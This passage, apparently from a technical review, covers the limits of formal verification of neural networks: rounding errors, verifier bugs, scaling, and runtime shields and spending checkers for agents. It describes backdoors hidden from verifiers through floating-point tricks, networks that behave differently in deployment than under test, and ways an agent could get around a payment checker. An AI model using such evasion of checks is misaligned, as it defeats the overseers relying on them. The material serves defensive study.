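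After eight hours of simulation, the estimate was accurate with probability at least 95.59%. The brakes were assumed to work with probability 99%, which gives 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59% for the whole system, at 99.8% confidence. Without the sensor guarantees, the figure was 91.55%.

The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The proof covers 53% of the scenes. In eight hours, Vin and colleagues ran 1,738 simulations of the remaining scenes without a failure, and the proof let them count another 1,980 sampled scenes as successes. Together, these results limit the chance of failure to 0.19%, at 99.9% confidence. With testing alone, they completed 1,752 simulations, also without a failure, and the limit was 0.39%.

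The drone comparison is more informative than the braking one. The simulations behind the lower braking figure tested only whether the distance estimate stayed within 0.1 metres of the truth, although Vin and colleagues describe that figure as the result of testing the whole system. The estimate was off by more than that in 220 of 3,594 valid runs. The car may have come too close in far fewer of them, so testing the safety rule directly might have given a better figure than either method did.

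Both case studies simulate the output of a vision network instead of running one. The simulated camera returns the true distance plus a small random error, and the drone's visual position estimates work in a similar way. The results therefore show how to combine evidence, but not how accurate a real network would be. They also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

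### When the images change

Suppose a detector never exceeds its error limit in clear weather but exceeds it on 2% of foggy images. If 5% of the calibration images are foggy, the average rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, the same as before. In a foggy run of 100 steps, however, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once is 87% if the errors are independent. The 10% bound holds on average over all runs, but not over foggy runs alone.

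If the car then moves to a city where half the images are foggy, the average rate rises to 1% per step. The union bound over 100 steps becomes 100%, which guarantees nothing. The engineers' calculation would still give 10%, because it uses only the old calibration images.

More generally, suppose the new conditions change the probability of any set of images by at most η. The chance of exceeding the limit is then at most 0.001 + η per step, or 0.1 + 100η over the run. Even at η = 0.01, the bound over the run is 1.1, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

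A learner can cause such a change by itself, because each new policy takes the car to different places, where the camera records different images. Recordings of a cautious driver contain few pedestrians 6 metres away, but a policy that has learned to pass closely would meet them often. This removes part of a shield's advantage. With correct state information, a shield's proof covers any learner, but a statistical error limit may hold only for the policy under which engineers measured it. They would have to recalibrate as the policy changes, or find separate limits for different distances and weather conditions.

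Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its operating assumptions no longer hold, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously, for example by braking the car. But if another trained network, such as the autoencoder described earlier, has to recognise unfamiliar images, the calculation must also include the rate at which it misses them.

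## Does a proof hold for the code and hardware that run the network?

Most network verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real-number arithmetic. The chip that runs the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds most results. Because of this rounding, a layer's output can also depend on the order in which its terms are added, which software determines. A property proved for the real-number network may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

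### Rounding and the order of addition

The main machine learning libraries use 32-bit floating point (float32) by default. This format holds about seven significant decimal digits, and just above 16,777,216 it can represent only every second whole number. The sum of three numbers then depends on which two the chip adds first:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to 16,777,216;
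- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A unit with 500 inputs adds up 500 products, and different libraries and chips group them differently. The same weights and input can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

Rounding can also break a property of a single formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises, but in float32 it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

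Errors of this size matter when a proof leaves no margin for them. The cart's invariant |x| ≤ 1 holds for network errors up to 0.4, and an error of 0.4 can take the cart exactly to 1. If rounding adds another 0.000001, the cart can leave the interval, where the proof doesn't cover its next step.

### Proved properties that fail in practice

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested small image classifiers that they had verified as robust with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They took 32 images from each of two datasets and adjusted their brightness until the verifier could only just confirm robustness. They then searched for a permitted change to each image that would alter the running network's classification. They found one in 82 of 320 cases, counting each image once for each of five implementations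 of the same network.

Every implementation had violations. The worst one, which used Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases. The other four together failed in 50 of 256. These rates don't apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset but for none of the adjusted versions. It wrongly certified robustness only for networks that Jia and Rinard had designed to cause such errors.

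Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network in which very large numbers cancel out. The network adds its terms in an order that preserves a small remainder, but the verifier, MIPVerify, rounded that remainder away. It therefore wrongly reported that the network gave the same answer for every input. It made this error in all 8,500 settings they tried, with each of three optimisers. They also used the design to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier, so that a particular input pattern triggers behaviour the verifier misses. Slightly perturbing the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

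*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes later work by Szász and colleagues in which features of the execution environment, such as its order of addition or its precision, trigger a change in the network's behavior. Such a network can behave as verified on the test machine but differently in use.

Murray also measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The tests used a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions, so rounding in the certifier could not cause a false result. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found counterexamples only when the allowed change to the input was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard limits of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for any certified test image.

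The results changed when Murray altered the networks so that large terms cancelled exactly in real arithmetic but left rounding errors in float32. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still approved most of the digit images. The search found counterexamples for 24 certified images of digits (0.25% of those certified), 204 of clothing (2.5%) and 370 of everyday objects (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss some. Rounding is therefore a small risk for an ordinary float32 network with slack in its proof, but a serious one if the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

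### Leaving a margin for rounding

The simplest remedy is to prove slightly more than the system needs. The invariant allows the cart's network to differ from −0.5x by up to 0.4, so verifying a limit of 0.39 leaves 0.01 for rounding error. The proof then holds for the running network only if someone also proves that the rounding error stays below 0.01. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing the margin, such as verifying a limit of 0.1 and then claiming 0.09999, because a network's design can make its rounding errors arbitrarily large.

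Murray's method calculates the margin. It starts from the network's lead, the amount by which the score of the chosen class exceeds that of a rival. If L limits how fast the lead can change with the input, then a change of size ε can reduce it by at most Lε. In real arithmetic, the answer is robust if the lead is greater than Lε for every rival. With rounding, the condition becomes

computed lead > Lε + E₁ + E₂,

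where E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at the original input, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the computed lead to the exact one at the original input, and back from exact to computed at the changed input. Suppose the computed lead is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The lead can fall by 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for rounding. The proof succeeds if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.1 and fails if both are 0.3.

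The error terms come from a standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products. The error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single operation. For 512 products, this factor is about 0.003% in float32, where u is 2⁻²⁴, and 28% in 16-bit floating point (float16), where u is 2⁻¹¹. The bound holds for any order of addition, so one calculation covers many different libraries and chips. Murray's method certified nothing at float16, because errors of this size also accumulate from layer to layer.

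Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, part of an older verifier called ERAN that also accounts for rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and for which the tool proved robustness. "With measurements" means Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic to get tighter error bounds.

| Test images | Murray: real numbers | Murray: float32 | Murray: float32 with measurements | GPUPoly: real numbers | GPUPoly: float32 |
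|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 0.02 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 0.02 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0 |

Accounting for rounding lowered the proof rate of Murray's method by less than three percentage points on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where the method lost more than half of its proofs. The network for 62 characters has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network, so network size doesn't explain the difference. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers, and the images' overall magnitude is much larger relative to the permitted change. Each check took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after up to 91 seconds of setup for each image network.

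The comparison between the two tools is less even than it appears in the table. All five networks were trained in a way that suits Murray's kind of check, while GPUPoly had to cover a smaller set of changes to each image. The effect of rounding within each tool is a more reliable result than the comparison between them. Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

### Verifying the code itself

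A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in C with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They reached no verdict on the other problems.

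C code specifies how a network runs in more detail than the usual network files do. ONNX, the standard exchange format, describes the layers and weights but leaves out implementation details that a proof about the running program needs. Even C code doesn't fully determine the program's results, because the accuracy of functions such as the exponential varies between libraries.

### Integer networks and a fixed order

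Many small devices run quantised networks, which replace floating-point numbers with low-precision integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no sum exceeds the largest integer the chip can store. But quantisation changes the function the network computes, so a proof about the original network may no longer hold. Suppose the cart's network stayed within 0.38 of −0.5x before quantisation, and quantisation shifts its output by up to 0.05. The output could then differ from −0.5x by up to 0.43, which is more than the invariant allows.

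One solution is to verify the quantised network directly. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the network's exact integer arithmetic as a mixed-integer program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Their method took about a tenth as long as earlier methods based on SMT solvers on problems that both approaches could solve.

Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. Suppose all weights and inputs to a layer are multiples of 1/8. Every exact product and sum is then a multiple of 1/64. If the accumulated rounding error is below 1/128, rounding the computed sum to the nearest 1/64 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition, so the verifier and the chip compute the same value. The network is coarser as a result and may be harder to train.

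Engineers can instead fix the order of operations and have the verifier model that order. This rules out optimisations such as Winograd convolution unless the verifier models them too, and a software update can invalidate the proof. Fixing the order only in the deployed network isn't enough. Zombori and colleagues' attack worked on a network with a fixed order because the verifier used a different one.

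Besides the order, the handling of extremely small numbers has to match. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time instead of using TensorFlow, because TensorFlow's float32 code replaces these numbers with zero. Murray's theory covers this behaviour with different constants, but the machine-checked part of it does not.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can have bugs as well as rounding errors. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the VNN-COMP competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so a false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample, and every tool may miss a counterexample that is rare.

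The organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a standard program that uses floating point. A tool could therefore lose points for a proof that is correct over the real numbers. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) instead uses test problems that contain hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong.

Tests like these can expose bugs but can't show that a verifier has none. A better safeguard is a certificate of the kind mentioned earlier, which a separate program can check. A counterexample is already easy to check, but a proof that none exists needs more explanation. Take the earlier network k(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) and the property k ≤ 0.6, and let y and z be the outputs of its two units, so that k = y − z. A certificate could consist of two cases:

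- **The first unit is active.** Then y = x. A ReLU output is never below its input, so z ≥ x − 0.5. Subtracting gives y − z ≤ 0.5, which contradicts k > 0.6.
- **The first unit is inactive.** Then y = 0 and z ≥ 0, so y − z ≤ 0, which again contradicts k > 0.6.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, that each inequality follows from the network, and that the arithmetic is right. It doesn't need a record of how the verifier found the cases or which ones it abandoned. The certificate for a large network has the same structure, with many more cases and a list of multipliers that shows how to combine the inequalities in each. Marabou can produce such certificates, and Imandra's verified checker can examine them.

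Checking a proof avoids the search, but a proof that needed 100,000 cases still has 100,000 cases to check. Exact fractions slow the check further, because their numerators and denominators can grow very long. Murray reports the difference for a related calculation, a bound on how far each layer can amplify its input. Exact fractions took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network alone. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic with a proved limit on its rounding error took 19.5 seconds for the whole network and gave almost identical bounds.

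### What a user still has to trust

Checking a certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. Tobler and colleagues' certifier was itself verified and used exact arithmetic, yet Murray found false certificates because the networks ran in float32.

| Component | What can go wrong | What reduces the risk | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
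| Verifier | A bug, or rounding in its own calculation | A certificate and a verified checker | The checker's reading of the network and the property |
| File conversion | The exported file differs from the deployed network | Verifying the final file and recording its hash | The program that loads the file |
| Compiler and libraries | They reorder sums or substitute a faster method | Error bounds for any order, or a proof about the compiled code | Functions and optimisations that the analysis doesn't model |
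| Chip | It rounds differently from the model, or has a fault | Integer arithmetic, or tests of its rounding | Hardware faults |

The hash can't show that a conversion before verification was correct.

Murray's own work proves its theory in Rocq, but the proof does not cover its certifier, a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the program. The use of AI matters little for the proofs, since Rocq checks every step and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main statements. The only checks on the Python program are an audit and a comparison with the verified certifier's results on three networks.

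### The same problem in a shield

A runtime shield avoids much of this problem because it checks the network's actual output, including any effects of rounding, a faulty conversion or a compiler bug. The user then has to trust only the shield and whatever it depends on.

The shield's code can also round in the wrong direction. Suppose the cart's worst possible next position is 1.00000001. In float32 this rounds to 1, so a shield that checks whether the position is at most 1 accepts an action that can take the cart outside the invariant. Rounding the result upwards, or using a limit of 0.999, fixes this with almost no downside. A shield for the cart needs only a few lines of code, so fully verifying it is far more realistic than fully verifying a large network.

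The shield must also finish on time. In the earlier braking example, a car was 19 metres from a wall, moving at 12 metres per second, and needed 14.4 metres to stop. If the brake command arrives half a second late, the car coasts another 6 metres before braking and hits the wall, even though the shield's calculation was correct. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on the delay, in this case below 0.38 seconds.

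Sensor errors use up the same 4.6 metres of slack, so the proof also needs a limit on them, as it did when the car estimated its distance from camera images.

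## How far do proofs reach the neural networks in use today?

A shield can protect a system regardless of which network it runs, but a proof about a network applies only to that network. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, VNN-COMP, has 138 million parameters, while robots and software agents now run models with billions. Parameter counts measure this gap only roughly, because some large networks are easy to verify and some very small ones are not.

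### Parameters, inputs and time

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, and returns a robot's next movement. OpenVLA, an openly released model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, and the language model inside it has 32 layers. The competition's largest network, VGGNet-16, is an image classifier with a simple layered design and roughly a fiftieth as many parameters. OpenVLA is a transformer, so the two image-classifying transformers in the competition's ViT benchmark are a closer comparison. According to Ladner and colleagues, these have only 2 and 3 layers and at most 76,000 parameters, yet the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left more than a third of their instances unsolved.

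The number of inputs often matters more than the number of parameters. One family of competition networks, which includes some transformers, has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and another has up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. A verifier can split such a small input space into pieces, however large the network is. Splitting doesn't work for the 150,528 pixel values of a VGGNet-16 image, although some VGGNet-16 instances let every value change.

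A proof may also cover very little of what a robot encounters. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, tests whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. The movement is typically limited to a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers that distance in a hundred-thousandth of a second.

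Longer time horizons widen the gap further. The closed-loop competition problems described earlier run for 10 to 50 steps in discrete time, with controllers of fewer than a thousand neurons. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 50 steps in five seconds. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and its input at each step includes the results of earlier ones. Daggitt and colleagues note that automated closed-loop analysis slows down rapidly as the system or the horizon grows. Their compositional method does not need a fixed horizon, but someone must first specify a property of the network that makes the whole system safe. There is no obvious candidate for such a property for a robot that follows spoken instructions in a kitchen.

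### Fitting the calculation into memory

Bound propagation, the basis of the leading verifiers, normally needs a network's weights and the tables of bounding slopes to fit on one graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured how much memory this takes for a network with 4,096 input units and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, or about 1.07 billion weights. The weights took about 4 gigabytes, and bounding the network's output for a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 gigabytes.

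The bounds take up most of the extra memory. A table with one slope for each pair of hidden unit and input, with 2,048 inputs, takes 2.1 gigabytes, and the calculation holds several such tables at a time. By comparison, OpenVLA's weights alone would take 28 gigabytes at the same precision.

The test shows that a verifier can process a billion weights, but it measured only memory use, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything. The network also had only one hidden layer, so it avoided the errors that build up with depth.

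Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways to share the work between processors, both borrowed from the training of large models. Splitting the weights and the bounds between two processors halved peak memory to 13.5 gigabytes each. To limit communication, their version used plain interval bounds inside each split section. In a digit classifier, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 with two such sections and by up to 792 with three. The bounds were still sound, but bounds that wide are unlikely to prove anything useful.

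The other method stores the weights in pieces and assembles each layer only when the calculation reaches it. It gave exactly the same bounds as a single processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. It helps less once branch-and-bound starts, because the adjustable slopes then take up most of the memory and this method doesn't divide them.

More hardware alone therefore won't close the gap. Research on larger language models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on bounding the outputs of GPT models. Verifying the compiled program instead of the network is harder still. Manino and colleagues found that software verifiers' success rate fell below 10% when a problem contained a whole network rather than a single layer or function.

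### Networks simplified for the verifier

Several competition benchmarks come from real applications, but their proposers changed the system so that verifiers could handle it.

| Application | Usual design | What the benchmark contains |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | YOLOv2, with a large network that processes the image | A much smaller image network, for pictures of 52 by 52 pixels |
| Database index | A tree of networks, in which one network's output selects the next | One larger network trained to do the work of the tree |
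| Image classification | A transformer with layer normalisation | A shallow, narrow transformer with batch normalisation |
| Quadrotor stability | The equations of flight | A small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations |
| Aircraft taxiing | A controller that receives camera images | The controller joined to a network that generates its images from four numbers |

The database index was originally a tree of networks. Verifiers couldn't handle the switch from one network to the next, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single network instead. α,β-CROWN proved every property in the benchmark, but a company that uses the original tree can't rely on those proofs.

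The taxiing benchmark changes the input instead of the controller. The input becomes four numbers, two for the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and two for variations in the surroundings. A generator turns these numbers into an image, and the controller responds to it. This reduces a problem about every possible image to one about four numbers, which nine of the competition's tools solved completely. It also moves the difficulty into the generator, because the proof covers only the images the generator can produce, and these may not include, for example, images with rain on the lens.

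### What the applied proofs establish

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks with a practical application, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Application | What a proof establishes | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | The estimate stays within limits, or moves in the expected direction, when sensor readings change | 45 | 17 | 0 |
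| Aircraft taxiing | The controller's output stays close to a linear formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Object recognition for indoor robots | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Power grid settings | The predicted settings exceed a physical or operating limit by no more than a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Databases and video streaming | The prediction error is bounded, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |

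Most of these problems are solved, but the properties are much weaker than "the system is safe". Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, proposed the first benchmark. Its networks read a series of sensor measurements and estimate how long a part, such as a bearing, will last. Some properties let between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40% and require the estimate to stay within limits. A network could satisfy these and still overestimate the life of every bearing. Other properties tie ranges of readings to an expected range of life, so their value depends on how well the engineer chose the ranges.

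The power grid benchmark shows how much can depend on who chooses the specification. Its proposers set the size of the load changes and the tolerances according to whether a simple search could easily find a violation, and they acknowledge that the load changes don't exactly follow physical laws. The 62 proofs show what verifiers can do with such networks, but a grid operator would need limits chosen to suit the grid.

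Daggitt and colleagues cite neural controllers in advisory systems for pilots and in cooling towers at the particle physics laboratory CERN as evidence that such controllers are effective in practice. That evidence does not prove that the aircraft or the plant is safe. The learning experiments with shields described earlier all took place in simulation.

Aviation manufacturers have a strong reason to take proofs further, because they need a regulator's approval for safety-critical functions. In 2023, Collins Aerospace and the European regulator EASA published a report on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the system meets its requirements. Proofs of robustness can contribute to that evidence by ruling out some kinds of unintended behaviour. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE address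 the wider development process in a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. A proof about a finished network can't replace evidence about its requirements, its training data or the hardware that runs it.

### Leaving the large model unverified

According to Manganaris and colleagues, large learned policies make it feasible to put robots in homes and hospitals, where people need more confidence in them, but the complexity that makes these policies capable also limits how far anyone can justify that confidence.

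In response, Zheng and colleagues propose an architecture in which the large model only fills in an explicit description of the scene, like the perception interface described earlier, and ordinary software plans from it. A monitor watches the learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one if a safety condition is about to fail. This moves the proof from the large model to the monitor, the fallback controller and the switching rule, all of which can be small.

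As with any shield, the size of the large model doesn't matter, but the accuracy of its scene description does. If the model leaves out a child, the monitor and the fallback controller will both treat the space where the child is as empty. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues treat the description as uncertain. They present the architecture as a research agenda and list the accuracy of such descriptions and the writing of specifications as open problems.

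A vision-language-action model that sends commands straight to the motors has no such description to check. A shield could still use separate sensors, such as a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object. It could then be possible to prove that the arm stops before it touches anything, but not that it picks up the right medicine.

### Checking what a language-model agent does

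A language-model agent works by calling tools that run code, search files or send payments. Each call is structured text, so a program can inspect it before it takes effect.

The guarantee can be very strong when the check covers everything the user wants. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and the theorem prover Lean checks them. Chiatti and colleagues point out that the network's choices remain opaque, but the finished proof is guaranteed to be correct. Nobody has to verify the network, though the user still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

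Most tasks have no such complete test. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to a total of £500 a day. A checker keeps the day's total b and permits a payment p only if b + p ≤ 500, then adds p to b. The total starts at 0, and no permitted payment can take it above 500, so by induction the agent never exceeds the limit. The proof holds for any language model, including one that an attacker has manipulated.

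It holds only if three things are true of the software around the model.

- **The rule has enough memory.** A checker that only limits each payment to £100 would permit six payments of £99, or £594 in total.
- **Checking and recording happen as one operation.** Suppose the total is £450 and the agent submits two payments of £40 at the same moment. If the checker examines both before it records either, it permits both, and the total reaches £530.
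- **Every payment passes through the checker.** An agent that can also open the company's banking website has a way around it.

Engineers can verify all of this with established methods because it concerns ordinary programs. But a £20 payment to a fraudster satisfies the rule, and so does an email that misleads a customer, which the rule doesn't mention. The proof shows that the checker enforces the stated limit on the actions it receives. It gives no evidence that the limit prevents the harm the company cares about, or that the model is safe.

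Another type of check runs while the model generates output. Chiatti and colleagues describe methods that give zero probability to any output that breaks a grammar, so every tool call has the required form, but a well-formed payment can still name the wrong supplier. Chiatti and colleagues also describe the choice of tool and the use of its results as often brittle, and an early mistake can carry over into later steps.

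Some rules, such as the rule that a chatbot must admit to being a machine when a user asks, depend on meaning, and no simple program can apply them. A small network could detect such questions before they reach the language model, and the safeNLP benchmark tests whether such a detector can be verified. For each sentence in the benchmark, a language model converts several variants with the same meaning into lists of 30 numbers, one per variant. The property to verify is that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. The benchmark also has a second classifier of the same size, trained on sentences about medical advice.

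Across the two classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes and proved the property for the rest. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs are limited too, because a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and no proof covers the model that turns sentences into numbers. Even if a detector recognised the question every time, the chatbot would still have to answer it truthfully.

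Developers of the largest language models publish system cards, which report test results and describe safeguards such as monitoring. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof about an action checker could support one step in such an argument, for example that an agent can't spend more than its limit, but other steps would still depend on tests.

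### Can the world model and the specification be good enough?

Some researchers want guarantees that go well beyond spending limits. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) argue that strong guarantees are attainable even for very capable AI. The 2024 paper's approach combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) replies that models and specifications of the real world can't be made adequate to support such guarantees.

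The disagreement is mostly about the first two components, and a faster verifier wouldn't resolve it. For example, suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 2% chance that the model omits something that could cause an accident. The overall bound is then 2.0001%. A proof a thousand times stronger would lower it only to 2.0000001%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the model.

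How much a modelling error matters depends on the kind of error. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of flight with a network that approximates them. If engineers can bound the approximation error, they can treat it as a disturbance and repeat the proof. The cart's invariant, for example, tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5, so it could still hold despite a small modelling error. Leaving out a cause is worse, because an error bound measured without that cause doesn't cover its effects. If a person can push the cart and the model contains no people, the bound will not cover the push.

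Defenders have several replies. They can make the model more pessimistic, though too much pessimism leaves no permitted actions. They can also monitor the system and switch to a fallback when reality departs from the model. If the switch prevented nine out of ten accidents from an incomplete model, the 2% in the example would fall to 0.2%. That is a large improvement but still 2,000 times the figure in the proof. The nine-out-of-ten estimate would also have to come from testing or judgement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also accepts a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty. This answers the objection that the world is unpredictable, but the bound is only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

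Specifications raise a similar problem. A limit on the concentration of a drug is easy to state and a doctor can judge whether it is right, but "do not manipulate the user" has no agreed quantity to limit. Language models could help by drafting specifications from written requirements. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking such drafts for consistency, for traceability to the requirements and against the system's observed behaviour. These checks can expose a contradiction or a misreading, but are much less likely to reveal a harm that nobody thought to include.

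The successful proofs in earlier sections support a narrow version of the defenders' claim. Cruise control and drug dosing can be described with a few known equations and a safety limit on something measurable. These proofs don't test the broader claim, because none of them involves an open-ended environment. Dickson's objection is strongest in such environments, but it doesn't show that a useful system must always act in one. Engineers can sometimes narrow the problem by restricting what the system can do. A warehouse robot behind a locked gate needs no model of the street outside, as long as the gate holds. An assistant that gives advice is harder to confine, because its effects depend on what people do with the advice.
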